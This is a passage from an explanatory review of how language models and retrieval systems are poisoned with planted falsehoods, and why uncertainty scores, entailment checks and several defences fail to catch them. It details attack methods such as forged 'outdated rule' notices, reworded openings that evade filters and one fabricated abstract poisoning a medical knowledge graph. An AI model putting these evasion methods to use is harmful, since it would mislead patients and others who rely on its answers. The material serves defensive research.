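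The test also needs a matched control and a measure of how much two clean models differ. Tian and Rizoiu trained a second truthful model with another seed for this purpose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which covers changes in models' behaviour more generally, describes a similar check comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. It also describes deciding in advance how small a difference counts as none, because failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. Another of its precautions is to test a known change, which here could mean planting a harmless false claim in a private copy of the model to confirm that the test finds it.

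The number of answers matters as much as the questions. A tester needs about 270 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false answers from 2% to 7%. Repeated answers to one question are not independent, because they tend to be right or wrong together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites work in which allowing for this repetition made the standard error more than three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument* recommends treating all the paraphrases of a question as one unit. These steps do not account for variation between training runs, which a tester can measure only by training more models.

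The main drawback is that someone must already suspect the claim. A hospital worried about herbs and blood thinners could instead test every known interaction. But testing 10,000 such claims would require 2.7 million answers from each model, and at a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would flag about 500 of them even if nobody had planted anything.

The matched control is hard to get outside a laboratory. Tian and Rizoiu could replace each false statement with a true one because they had written the false ones. A developer who doesn't know which web pages are false cannot do that, and an outside tester has no access to the training data. The closest substitute is an older model whose training data predates the suspect pages, but it will differ from the new one in many other ways.

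## Why uncertainty scores rate planted falsehoods as confident answers

An uncertainty score estimates, from a model's own output, how sure the model is of an answer. A developer can compute one for any question without knowing the right answer, then have a person check the doubtful cases. Unlike a test written for one claim, this doesn't require anyone to suspect the claim beforehand. It would expose the velmoss claim if the model were unsure of it. A thoroughly poisoned model would probably be confident, because training rewards a model for matching the text it is given, and the seller wrote much of the text about velmoss.

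### Calibrated to the corpus

Suppose *n* training passages say that velmoss is dangerous with blood thinners and *m* say that it is safe, all in similar contexts. At each passage, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives "safe" a probability of *p* and "dangerous" the rest, the total penalty is

*L*(*p*) = −*m* log *p* − *n* log(1 − *p*).

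The penalty is smallest where its slope, −*m* ÷ *p* + *n* ÷ (1 − *p*), equals zero, which happens at

*p* = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m*).

An ideal learner therefore gives the false answer exactly as often as the corpus does. With 150 false articles and 50 honest ones, it assigns "safe" a probability of 75%, and its average penalty is 0.56 nats per passage (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). A model that assigned the correct answer, "dangerous", a probability of 99% would average 3.46 nats. Further training on the same passages would push it back towards the seller's claim.

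A model is calibrated if about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. The ideal learner is perfectly calibrated to its corpus, since 75% of the passages describe the combination as safe. But the patient wants to know whether the combination is actually safe, and it is dangerous every time. More training on the same text won't fix this, because the model is already doing what training rewards.

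The argument assumes that true and false statements appear in similar contexts. If they don't, a model can use the context to tell them apart. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy world in which each text makes two statements that are either both true or both random. A model can predict the second statement better if it infers from the first whether the text is truthful. A real model might similarly learn that pages full of miracle cures are unreliable, but if a seller imitates ordinary medical writing, the context contains few signs that the text is unreliable.

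In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the frequency argument by training small models from scratch on maths problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the combined probability it gave all the wrong ones the error generator could produce. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution a share of exactly 50%.

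When the errors were random, the correct solution's share reached 59% in the largest of the four main models, which had 86 million parameters. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was 43.5–48.8% across the four sizes, or 46.7–49.3% for problems where both solutions had the same length. The models filtered out some of the random errors but none of the consistent ones. A planted claim is more like the consistent rule, since every article repeats that velmoss is safe. Consistency doesn't always protect a falsehood, though, because the correct solution's share was 55.6% with another kind of single false rule. The models were tiny and learned only maths, so these results are indirect evidence about drug facts in a commercial model.

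The same experiments show how varied errors weaken one another. When Krestnikov used two false rules instead of one, the smallest model preferred the correct solution to a sampled wrong one in 79% of comparisons, up from 47%. The correct solution's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, but the two false rules now split the rest. When articles all repeat one false claim, the probability isn't split between competing errors in this way.

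Larger models don't always match frequencies either, as the abrupt switches in *Layer of Truth* showed. The frequency argument is best treated as a baseline explanation of why a model can be confident and wrong even when nothing went wrong in training.

### Four kinds of score

The simplest score uses token probability, the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. A common version averages them:

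*P*<sub>mean</sub> = (1 ÷ *T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *P*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *y*<sub><*t*</sub>, *X*),

where *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*T*</sub> are the answer's tokens and *X* is the question together with any retrieved passages. Perplexity uses the same probabilities but falls as they rise. Both scores mix up uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that is certain about France's capital may still divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

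Stated confidence is a number the model gives when asked how sure it is, such as a percentage or a rating from 1 to 5. Anyone can get one from a commercial chatbot, but the model generates the number as text, and it doesn't have to match the model's internal probabilities.

Sampling consistency measures how similar a model's answers are when a tester asks the same question several times. The model generates its words partly at random, so it tends to give different answers when it is unsure.

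Semantic entropy improves on this by comparing meanings instead of wording. The tester samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other in the context of the question, a judgement that the tester leaves to a second language model. The score is then

SE(*x*) = −Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *P*(*c* | *x*) log *P*(*c* | *x*),

where *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability of meaning *c* in reply to question *x*. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the tester can use the share of sampled answers with each meaning.

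### Ten answers about velmoss

Suppose a tester asks the same question ten times and the answers have four different meanings, split 4, 3, 2 and 1. The semantic entropy is

−(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 1.28 nats.

If all ten answers agree, the only probability is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the score is 0 whether or not the answers are true.

| Ten answers about velmoss and blood thinners | Semantic entropy | Likely explanation |
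|---|---|---|
| Four different meanings, split 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | The model is guessing |
| 10 "dangerous" | 0 | It learned the truth |
| 9 "dangerous", 1 "safe" | 0.33 | The planted claim had little effect |
| 5 "dangerous", 5 "safe" | 0.69 | The planted claim half succeeded |
| 1 "dangerous", 9 "safe" | 0.33 | It mostly succeeded |
| 10 "safe" | 0 | It succeeded completely |

As the model gives the planted answer more often, the uncertainty score rises, peaks when the true and planted answers are equally common, and falls back to zero when the model gives only the planted one. The score can therefore reveal a half-successful poisoning but will miss a complete one. Near-complete poisoning is also easy to miss, because if the model gives the planted answer "safe" 95% of the time, all ten samples will be "safe" in about 60% of tests.

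Even at its peak, the entropy of a conflict between two answers is well below that of the guessing in the first row. A developer who sets the threshold at 1 nat to catch guesses would never catch a conflict between one true answer and one planted claim. Varied errors are easier to detect. If a model gives the right answer half the time and spreads the other half evenly over 12 wrong ones, the entropy is 1.94 nats, which is above that threshold.

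The score is therefore least useful on topics where a planted claim is most likely to succeed. On a subject such as aspirin, honest text would probably keep some of the sampled answers correct, and their disagreement with the false ones would raise the entropy. In a data void there may be almost no honest text, so the ideal learner would give the false answer nearly every time, and the entropy would be close to zero.

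The result also depends on what the tester asks. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire study, the false story stayed the same while the number of arrests varied. Asking for the number might produce high entropy, while asking whether police had arrested people for arson might get the same false answer every time.

### Where semantic entropy works

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed their method to catch confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In one of their examples, a model asked the same question twice names a cancer drug's target correctly the first time and incorrectly the second. They explicitly exclude models that are consistently wrong because they learned from erroneous data, so missing planted falsehoods is not a flaw in the method as they describe it. A blog post of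 the same title from OATML, the researchers' group at Oxford, repeats the warning for models trained on incorrect facts.

Semantic entropy works fairly well on arbitrary errors, the kind it was meant to detect. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using ten answers per question. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, averaged 0.691. These tests also counted consistent errors, so semantic entropy probably did better on arbitrary errors alone.

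Semantic entropy has also worked on medical questions. When GPT-4o answered 1,670 questions from a British examination in obstetrics and gynaecology, it had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. On 105 questions for which specialists judged the answers, its AUROC was 0.97. However, the software successfully grouped the answers by meaning for only 30% of the questions.

Nobody had planted claims in these tests, so the figures give a hospital little evidence that the score would catch a planted claim about velmoss. The examination covers established medicine, on which a model's training text is mostly accurate, so the model's errors there are more likely to be guesses than falsehoods it has learned.

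### Confidence when the passages are false

Retrieval makes the comparison easier to run, because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without planted passages. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The clean version of each question came with five genuine passages. In the poisoned version, texts generated with the PoisonedRAG method replaced two of them.

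The model's average token probability was higher and varied less when the planted texts were present, and its answers were more alike across ten samples. A check that flagged uncertain answers would therefore tend to flag clean answers before poisoned ones. Ren and colleagues call this effect "blind confidence" and look for signs of poisoning in the model's attention instead.

Planted texts typically state their answer outright, whereas the genuine passages require the model to combine facts, which leaves more room for doubt. This difference, rather than falsehood, may cause the extra confidence. True passages that stated the answer just as plainly might have raised confidence as much, but the experiment didn't test any. The cause matters little to a user, since a seller of velmoss would also state the claim plainly.

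Other researchers looked at stated confidence and measured its expected calibration error. This groups a model's answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*N*<sub>*b*</sub> ÷ *N*) × |accuracy<sub>*b*</sub> − confidence<sub>*b*</sub>|,

where *N*<sub>*b*</sub> is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. If a model says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, the error is 0.30.

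In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage supporting the right answer, then added two passages supporting a wrong one. The models' average confidence stayed about the same, even though the passages contradicted each other. Their calibration error rose by 31.6% and 35.1%, and their confidence became a less reliable guide to which answers were right. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident on average.

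Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy even before poisoning. With ordinary Wikipedia search results, the four models that Liu and colleagues tested had average calibration errors above 0.4, and poisoning made their stated confidence even less reliable.

### Wrong building rules, stated firmly

Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), measured several kinds of confidence in one LightRAG system. LightRAG is open-source retrieval software that searches both passages and an automatically built map of the entities in them. The corpus was official guidance on UK building regulations, and the 150 test questions covered rules such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

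When planted passages targeted about half of the questions, the share of fully correct answers fell from 89.6% to 68.0%. The share of answers in strongly assertive language fell by only 4.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and hedging words appeared about as often as before. Under poisoning, 75% of incorrect answers were strongly worded, compared with 56% of correct ones, but this difference is uncertain because only 16 answers were incorrect.

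In a later run, the thesis had the model rate its own answers from 1 to 5.

| | Clean corpus | Poisoned corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated 5 | 95% | 75% |
| Fully correct answers among those rated 5 | 91.4% | 61.6% |
| Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.309 |
| AUROC of the rating | 0.650 | 0.489 |

The model's confidence fell, as the first row shows, and a system operator might notice that fewer answers were getting top ratings. But the lower ratings did not help identify the wrong answers, since an AUROC of 0.489 is no better than guessing.

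On the targeted questions alone, correct answers usually had lower ratings than incorrect ones (AUROC 0.188). The model rated 134 of those answers 5, and only 11.9% of them were fully correct. The model may have given lower ratings when it detected conflicting passages, and may also have been more likely to answer correctly in those cases. The wording of the answers gives this some support, since 9.4% of correct answers mentioned conflicting sources under poisoning and none did with the clean corpus. An operator who discarded low-rated answers would therefore discard many that had not repeated the planted claim.

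The thesis tested one system with one main model on a small, curated corpus. It registered its hypotheses before running the attacks, which makes selective reporting less likely, but it added the self-ratings afterwards.

### Fast decision models

Some newer models are trained to report reliable confidence. They choose an action from a list, such as which button to click on a web page, and return a probability for each option without writing any reasoning beforehand. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on 1,440 artificial browser tasks, most of which required simple arithmetic or comparing numbers on the page.

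The researchers added a comment to each page that contained either a false result or a false interpretation of the numbers. They class this as prompt injection, but the comments contained false statements and no commands, so the test is also relevant to planted claims. Each table cell lists the average confidence, then the accuracy.

| Model | Clean page | False result | False interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
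| Jev 1.13 | 93% / 95% | 83% / 37% | 76% / 37% |
| Jev 1.14 | 95% / 96% | 86% / 80% | 80% / 27% |
| Luna Decisions | 77% / 79% | 79% / 34% | 55% / 45% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 90% / 94% | 89% / 43% | 79% / 40% |

The calibration error was 1.7–3.4% on clean pages. On pages with the planted false comments, it ranged from 6.9% to 52.8% and exceeded 38% in six of the eight combinations of model and comment.

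Setting a minimum confidence would not have solved the problem. The false result led Jev 1.13 to give wrong answers on 838 tasks that it had answered correctly on the clean page, and the model gave 631 of these wrong answers a confidence of at least 80%. Li and colleagues also found that raising the minimum could increase the share of wrong decisions among those that met it.

The results may not apply to chatbots that reason before they answer. On 48 of the tasks, Luna Decisions answered 29% of the poisoned versions correctly. GPT-6 Luna, which shares its base model, answered 83% correctly after about 30 tokens of reasoning. The arithmetic tasks favour reasoning because the correct numbers are still in the text and the model can check the comment against them, whereas it couldn't use arithmetic to discover that velmoss is dangerous.

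### Why entailment checks approve planted claims

An entailment check compares a chatbot's answer with a source outside the model. A second model receives the answer and the passage it cites, and classifies the passage as supporting the answer, contradicting it or doing neither. This catches answers that cite a page for something the page doesn't say. But if the seller's article states that velmoss is safe with blood thinners, and the chatbot repeats this and cites the article, the answer passes the check because the passage supports it.

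In He's thesis, when planted passages could reach the model, the checker's confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with an AUROC of only 0.21 among answers that passed the check. Random scores would give 0.5. Of the 115 wrong answers that passed, 110 cited a planted passage. The checker's average confidence was 0.74 for those answers and 0.64 for correct ones.

Among the passed answers that cited no planted passage, the checker's AUROC was 0.81, so support was a reasonable sign of truth when the sources were genuine. A planted passage probably scores higher than a genuine one because someone wrote it to answer that question, while the real rule may be in a table or depend on conditions elsewhere in the document. When a filter removed passages from documents outside an approved list, the AUROC was 0.58, still only slightly better than guessing.

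The check made the attack succeed less often mainly because the system stopped answering, and it also rejected many good answers. In the thesis's tests with the check as the only defence, the system withheld 72% of its answers to the targeted questions, and accuracy on the other questions fell from 90% to 15%. In the main set of runs, the checker never reported a contradiction, and the system withheld only answers that the checker could neither confirm nor refute.

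A planted passage can even present the true answer as outdated. The thesis added forged notices announcing that a 2026 amendment had changed a building rule, and all 18 answers in this test repeated the false change. They typically gave the real stair width of 800 mm as the old rule and 900 mm as the current one. The thesis's scoring often marked such answers correct because they contained the right number. An entailment check would be unlikely to flag them, since the genuine document supports the 800 mm figure and the forged notice supports the change to 900 mm.

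### When conflicting passages raise uncertainty

It would be natural to expect a planted passage to make a model less certain when the other passages contradict it. Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, start from this expectation. Their method replaces one of five retrieved documents with a planted one and gives each document *i* an influence score,

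influence(*i*) = *H*(all five documents) − *H*(document *i* alone),

where *H* is the semantic entropy of the model's answers. Among 3,000 wrong answers, the planted document had the highest score in 86% of cases.

The first term is the same for all five documents, so the ranking depends only on the second. The planted document comes first because the model's answers are most consistent when it reads that document alone. The result therefore fits Ren and colleagues' finding that planted text makes a model more confident. It isn't evidence that planted documents raise uncertainty, because it doesn't show whether adding the planted document to four genuine ones raises the entropy. Gerami and colleagues also calculate entropy from how similar the answers are, without grouping them by meaning, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the original method.

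Better evidence for the expectation comes from studies whose results mostly count against it. The building-regulation model gave itself fewer top ratings after poisoning. Luna Decisions' average confidence fell from 77% to 55% when a comment misinterpreted the numbers, but stayed level when the comment gave a false result. Across all the fast models, the false comments reduced the probability of the correct action in 87–99% of the tasks that a model had answered correctly on the clean page.

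Planted text often lowers the probability a model gives to the correct action, but this drop is hard to detect without knowing which action is correct or having a clean copy of the page for comparison. An ordinary user sees only the model's final confidence, which may still be 80% or more.

### Claims learned in training

Researchers have rarely measured uncertainty scores on models that learned a planted claim in training. Experiments with retrieved passages can't replace those measurements, because a model that learned the claim in training has no conflicting documents in its context when it answers.

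Tian and Rizoiu's capital-city experiment comes closest to a direct measurement. After 500 false statements per country, their smallest model gave the true and planted capitals almost equal probability. The true capital was more probable by an average of 0.15 nats per token in 15 cases, and the planted one by an average of 0.30 in the other 18.

If the two capitals are treated as the only possible answers, these leads give the planted one 46% of the probability in the first group and 57% in the second, or about 52% overall. The frequency argument predicts almost the same figure. Assuming the training data contained 465 true statements per country, as it did in the runs with 1,000 false ones, the false share was

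500 ÷ (500 + 465) = 52%.

This close agreement is probably partly luck. The model had also read about these capitals in pretraining, and a lead averaged over tokens is not the same as the probability of writing an answer. But the result suggests that a partly poisoned model can split its probability about evenly between two answers, which raises the two-way entropy from near zero to about 0.69 nats. A developer who sampled several answers might have noticed this.

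With 1,000 false statements, the predicted share is 68%, and this model assigned the planted capital a higher probability in every direct comparison. A product that always gives the model's most probable answer would repeat the falsehood every time. If the model's probabilities matched the predicted share, about three in ten random samples would still be correct, and the entropy would be 0.62 nats. Random sampling can therefore reveal a conflict that users of such a product never see, but the chance of this falls to zero as the false share approaches 100%.

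Comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers can't replace sampling, because Tian and Rizoiu's models sometimes wrote the planted capital even though they assigned the true one a higher probability. The reverse never happened in those runs, so the comparison could only err by making a model look safer than it was.

In *Layer of Truth*, the share of ambiguous replies stayed steady. This is weaker evidence that uncertainty need not rise, because a model can answer clearly each time and still give different answers to the same question.

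Researchers could test this directly by training models with different shares of false text on a topic, asking each model about the planted claim many times, and comparing the semantic entropy of its answers with that of a matched control. If the frequency argument is right, entropy will peak when about half the relevant text is false and then decline. The test should also include unrelated questions, because forgetting could raise entropy on every subject.

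## Checks that can expose planted falsehoods

A model that has thoroughly learned a planted claim states it confidently, and an entailment check will pass any answer that matches the planted page. To expose the claim, a tester needs information the attacker didn't supply, which can come from a database of established facts, other documents, the model's internal state, or a user who notices a wrong answer. Developers can also try to prevent models from learning planted claims by training them to reject falsehoods in general.

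| Approach | Point of comparison | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-graph screen | Recorded medical facts | The model's answers |
| Separate answer from each passage | The other retrieved passages | The retrieval system, with many extra model calls |
| Consistency check | What the model learned in training | The retrieved passages and a model to query |
| Attention detector or falsity readout | The model's internal state | The model's weights |
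| Traceback | An answer that someone has reported as wrong | The retrieval corpus and its search tool |
| Training on labelled falsehoods | Fact-checkers' corrections | The ability to fine-tune the model |

### Checking answers against recorded facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as a link recording that warfarin interacts with aspirin. Alber's team, which poisoned The Pile with medical falsehoods, built a screen that compares a model's answers with a graph of biomedical facts. Such a check typically extracts each medical statement from an answer, rewrites it as a link between two terms, and flags the statement if the graph doesn't contain that link.

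The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content from the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone. It ran in near-real time on consumer-grade hardware and does not depend on a particular model, so a hospital could apply it to a commercial chatbot without access to its weights.

The team also reports an F1 score of 85.7%. This score combines sensitivity, the share of harmful passages that the screen flags, with precision, the share of flagged passages that are harmful:

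F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity).

With a sensitivity of 91.9%, an F1 of 85.7% implies a precision of about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. That precision applies only to the mix of harmful and harmless passages in the test, which can't be determined from the F1 score alone. If half of the test passages were harmful, the screen must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. In a hospital where 2% of answers are harmful, only about 8% of its alarms would then be correct. If 7% of the test passages were harmful, the screen flagged only 1.7% of the harmless ones, and about half of its alarms in the same hospital would be correct.

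A graph also has to cover the subject, and it probably has no entry for velmoss. A screen that flags every statement missing from the graph will catch the claim that velmoss is safe, but it will also flag true statements about new drugs. A screen that flags only statements that contradict the graph will miss the velmoss claim. Neither will catch a leaflet that recommends herbs and leaves out the warning, because the leaflet contains no false statement.

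The graph can also be poisoned. Software builds many medical graphs by extracting links from published papers, sometimes including unreviewed preprints. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, built one from 3.8 million papers and used it to rank 16,468 drugs by their relevance to a disease. For 71.3% of drug–disease pairs, adding a single fabricated abstract promoting the drug was enough to move it from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

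One abstract has so much influence because the software turns it into a link, and a single link can greatly change a ranking. When Yang and colleagues inserted one false link directly, the share of promoted drugs in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, which is consistent with findings on other thinly covered subjects. Larger and more varied graphs were harder to manipulate, as was a graph built from peer-reviewed articles instead of preprints. Removing suspicious links under a strict threshold weakened the attack, but a strict threshold also discards more genuine links. A checker based on GPT-4 was less useful, since 78.2% of the fabricated papers passed even its strict setting.

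The experiment measured drug rankings and did not test whether a screen like Alber's would approve a false answer. But if the false link is in the graph, looking it up will appear to confirm the claim. A graph that experts maintain by hand would be much harder to poison but slower to include new drugs and newly discovered interactions. Peer review can also miss falsehoods, as it did with the *Cureus* paper that cited the invented disease bixonimania.

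### Comparing passages with one another

A retrieval system usually gives the model all the fetched passages together, so one planted passage can influence how the model reads the rest. CorruptRAG exploits this by describing the true answer as outdated. RobustRAG, a defence that several of the retrieval papers test, has the model answer from each passage separately. It then builds the final answer from the keywords that occur often enough across these answers. Because the model reads each passage alone, a planted passage that dismisses other sources can't affect how the model reads them.

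This works only while honest passages outnumber planted ones. If two planted passages call velmoss safe and three honest ones call it dangerous, the system answers that it is dangerous. Replacing one of the honest passages with a planted one reverses the answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) state in *Who Taught the Lie?* that RobustRAG fails once an attacker has planted more than half of the retrieved texts.

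How often that happens depends on what share of the passages on the topic are planted and on how the search ranks passages. If a search picks five passages on the topic at random, planted ones will form a majority about 4% of the time when their share is 17%, and half the time when it is 50%. Real searches don't pick at random, and attackers write passages to match the question. In the benchmark's original Natural Questions corpus, about 96% of the passages fetched were planted, so a vote would almost always have given the wrong answer.

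Published tests of these defences mostly use easier conditions. *TRIS* compared its own filter with RobustRAG and another filter, TrustRAG, with 50 retrieved documents and five planted ones per question, so planted documents made up at most 10% of the retrieved set. The figures below are for the PoisonedRAG attack, with 100 questions from each dataset and GPT-3.5-turbo as the model.

| Defence | Natural Questions: planted / right answer | HotpotQA: planted / right answer | MS-MARCO: planted / right answer |
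|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 33% | 87% / 13% | 64% / 32% |
| RobustRAG | 2% / 63% | 1% / 5% | 5% / 76% |
| TrustRAG | 2% / 74% | 11% / 57% | 20% / 60% |
| TRIS | 3% / 74% | 14% / 58% | 4% / 76% |

Without an attack, the system answered 74–82% of the questions correctly. All three defences greatly reduced the planted answers. RobustRAG cut them to 1% on HotpotQA, but the system then gave hardly any right answers. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several articles, which a model can't do if it reads each passage alone. This may not explain the whole drop, because a repeat with 30 questions and the same setting gave 53% right answers. *TRIS* reports both results without reconciling them. It also used a simplified version of RobustRAG, so the original software might perform differently.

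RobustRAG also needs a lot of compute, making 31–36 model calls per question in these tests. The default TRIS filter takes about a third of a second, including the time to generate the answer. It uses a second encoder to cluster the retrieved documents and keeps the largest cluster. It also removes documents whose opening words nearly repeat the question, a common feature of laboratory attacks.

Most of the protection comes from the rule about opening words. Used alone, it cut planted answers on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. But an attacker can reword the opening. When the researchers tested this, almost all the planted documents still ranked in the top 50, and the planted answer appeared on 32% of Natural Questions and 44% of HotpotQA questions despite the filter. The velmoss seller doesn't know what patients will type, so he or she probably wouldn't have repeated a question word for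 word anyway.

With only five retrieved documents, the usual number in the retrieval experiments, the filter failed almost completely, and the system gave the planted answer 85–93% of the time. *TRIS* attributes this to clustering being unreliable with so few documents. Another likely cause is the filter's fallback, which passes every document to the model if the filter rejects them all. If planted documents fill all five places, rejecting them therefore has no effect.

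The paper also argues that adding more planted documents cannot overwhelm TRIS as it could a vote, because planted answers stayed at 4% with up to 20 planted documents. That test used only 25 questions, so 4% is one answer. If the system retrieved 50 documents, as in the main tests, even 20 planted ones were a minority. A filter that keeps the largest cluster could well keep the planted documents once they make up that cluster.

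### Comparing passages with what the model learned

Asking a model the question without any documents can expose a planted page that contradicts the model's training. TRIS includes an optional check that does this, then compares each document with the model's answer. The check removes documents that strongly contradict that answer, unless they contain signs of a genuine update. It keeps the document when the model isn't confident.

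The check made no difference on its own, leaving planted answers at 68% on Natural Questions. Combined with the filter, it lowered planted answers from 32% to 15% against the reworded documents and raised right answers from 43% to 61%. It also added 16–19 seconds per question, which may be acceptable for a medical query but is too slow for ordinary search.

False alarms can help the attacker, because each genuine document the check removes increases the planted documents' share of what remains. Against the original attack on HotpotQA, the filter alone held planted answers to 12%, but adding the check raised them to 31%. A model that checks for a direct answer may wrongly flag a passage that supplies only one fact in a chain.

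The check also depends on what the model learned in training:

| What the model learned | What a retrieved page says | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Velmoss is dangerous | It is safe | The check removes the planted page |
| Nothing about velmoss | It is safe | The check keeps the planted page |
| Velmoss is safe | It is safe | The planted page and the planted belief agree |
| Velmoss is safe | It is dangerous | The check may remove the honest warning |

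The researchers tested the second case with ten questions about events after the model's training data ended. The check abstained on all ten, so it removed no documents, honest or planted. Only the other filters caught the planted ones.

The last two cases can arise when a seller's articles reach both the training data and the search index, and the check would then protect the falsehood. *TRIS* excludes poisoned training data from its threat model, so its results don't measure how often this would happen. A model trained before the articles appeared would be a safer reference, but it would also reject discoveries made since then.

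### Signals inside the model

An operator with access to a model's weights can look at how it processes the documents instead of judging its answer. As a model writes each token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much that token contributes. Ren and colleagues found that these weights tend to concentrate on planted documents. Their detector, D-SCAN, adds up the weights on each document *k* and divides by its length *L*<sub>*k*</sub>:

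*A*<sub>*k*</sub> = (1 ÷ *L*<sub>*k*</sub>) × total attention to document *k*.

It converts these values into shares that add up to 1, then calculates their entropy the same way as semantic entropy, but over documents instead of meanings.

Five documents with equal shares give an entropy of 1.61. If two planted documents take 40% each and the other three split the rest equally, the entropy falls to 1.27. A simple classifier combines this measure with similar ones for individual tokens.

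On three sets of questions that require several facts, D-SCAN distinguished poisoned from clean cases with an AUROC of 0.83–0.93 when it analysed ten answers per question. With one answer, the AUROC was 0.80–0.88, so D-SCAN can run during normal use with little extra computation. It also worked when the planted claim had not changed the model's answer, so an operator could learn of an attack before it changed an answer. But an AUROC of 0.83 means that the detector rates a clean case as more suspicious than a poisoned one in 17% of random pairs. Half the test cases were poisoned. If planted text were rare, as it probably is in most real corpora, a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

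The detector learned from labelled examples of PoisonedRAG text, and the researchers tested it on the same type of attack, always with two planted documents among five. Genuine documents may produce the same pattern. If only one of five pages discusses velmoss and blood thinners, a model should give that page most of its attention whether or not it is accurate. If all five pages are planted, the attention could be spread as evenly as across five genuine ones. The researchers didn't test either case, or an attacker trying to avoid the detector.

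Asking a model directly whether the documents contain poison requires no access to model weights, but the results were erratic. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.79–0.85, but a 30-billion-parameter one was barely better than guessing.

Attention patterns can't reveal a claim that the model learned in training, because no planted document is present when it answers. Sutradhar and Roger instead checked whether the model internally represents a statement as false. They used a tool called a Jacobian lens, which converts the state of a middle layer into the words that state points towards. Their score, which is not a probability, is the average number of the ten strongest words that meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken" in English or Chinese.

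The main model was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The researchers took these readings just after the model processed a statement in its prompt, before it generated any text.

| Model and statement in the prompt | Average number of falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Original model, true fact | 0.007 |
| Original model, false fact | 0.534 |
| Model trained on documents about that false fact | 0.006 |
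| Model trained on a different false fact | 0.324 |

A false statement in the prompt therefore left a clear trace inside the model, and training on documents that supported the statement removed that trace. The last row shows that the model could still recognise other false facts after this training, though the signal for them was weaker. The difference between prompting and training fits Slocum's finding that models give up a false fact more easily when it comes from a prompt than when they learned it in training.

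The researchers got the same result when they fitted a new lens to each trained model. This check addresses the possible objection that training changed the model's internal representations so much that the lens fitted to the original model could no longer read them.

The readout can expose a falsehood only if the model treats it as false. An ordinary model that has learned nothing about velmoss may show no falsity signal when it reads the seller's page. Each trained model had also learned from 10,000 documents about one fact, which is far more concentrated exposure than most web campaigns could achieve. Less concentrated exposure might leave some of the signal, which would be worth testing.

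The readout is also some way from being a practical detector. Sutradhar and Roger report averages, but they don't choose a threshold and measure false alarms. The strength of the signal also didn't reliably predict how well a false fact would withstand argument. In one trained model, facts with a stronger signal were easier to dislodge by arguing, but an earlier version of the same model showed no such relationship.

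Developers might also detect concentrated training by checking whether a model has become worse than its predecessor at telling real names from invented ones. For invented names, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, while models trained on one false fact gave it 34%. This check wouldn't identify the planted claim, and a few hundred scattered articles might not cause this decline.

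### Tracing an error back to a document

Once somebody has reported a wrong answer, the operator of a retrieval system can look for the document that caused it. RAGForensics, a tool that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, developed for this purpose, works in a loop:

1. It repeats the search for the user's question.
2. It asks a language model whether each retrieved passage pushes towards the reported answer.
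3. It removes the passages that do and searches again, until all the retrieved passages pass.

The loop matters because a seller may have planted more passages than one search returns.

In tests with three attacks and three datasets, RAGForensics wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the legitimate passages and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. A method that looked for unusual wording missed every planted passage in Natural Questions because the planted text was too fluent. RAGForensics still missed fewer than 5% of planted passages when attackers knew how it worked and tried either to mislead its judgement or to make their passages look legitimate.

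*Who Taught the Lie?* disagrees about the second kind of attacker, reporting that RAGForensics fails when planted text disguises its connection to the wrong answer. The paper's own tool, RAGOrigin, therefore doesn't rely on one model's judgement. It gives each candidate passage *u* a responsibility score,

*R*(*u*) = [*E*(*u*) + *S*(*u*) + *G*(*u*)] ÷ 3,

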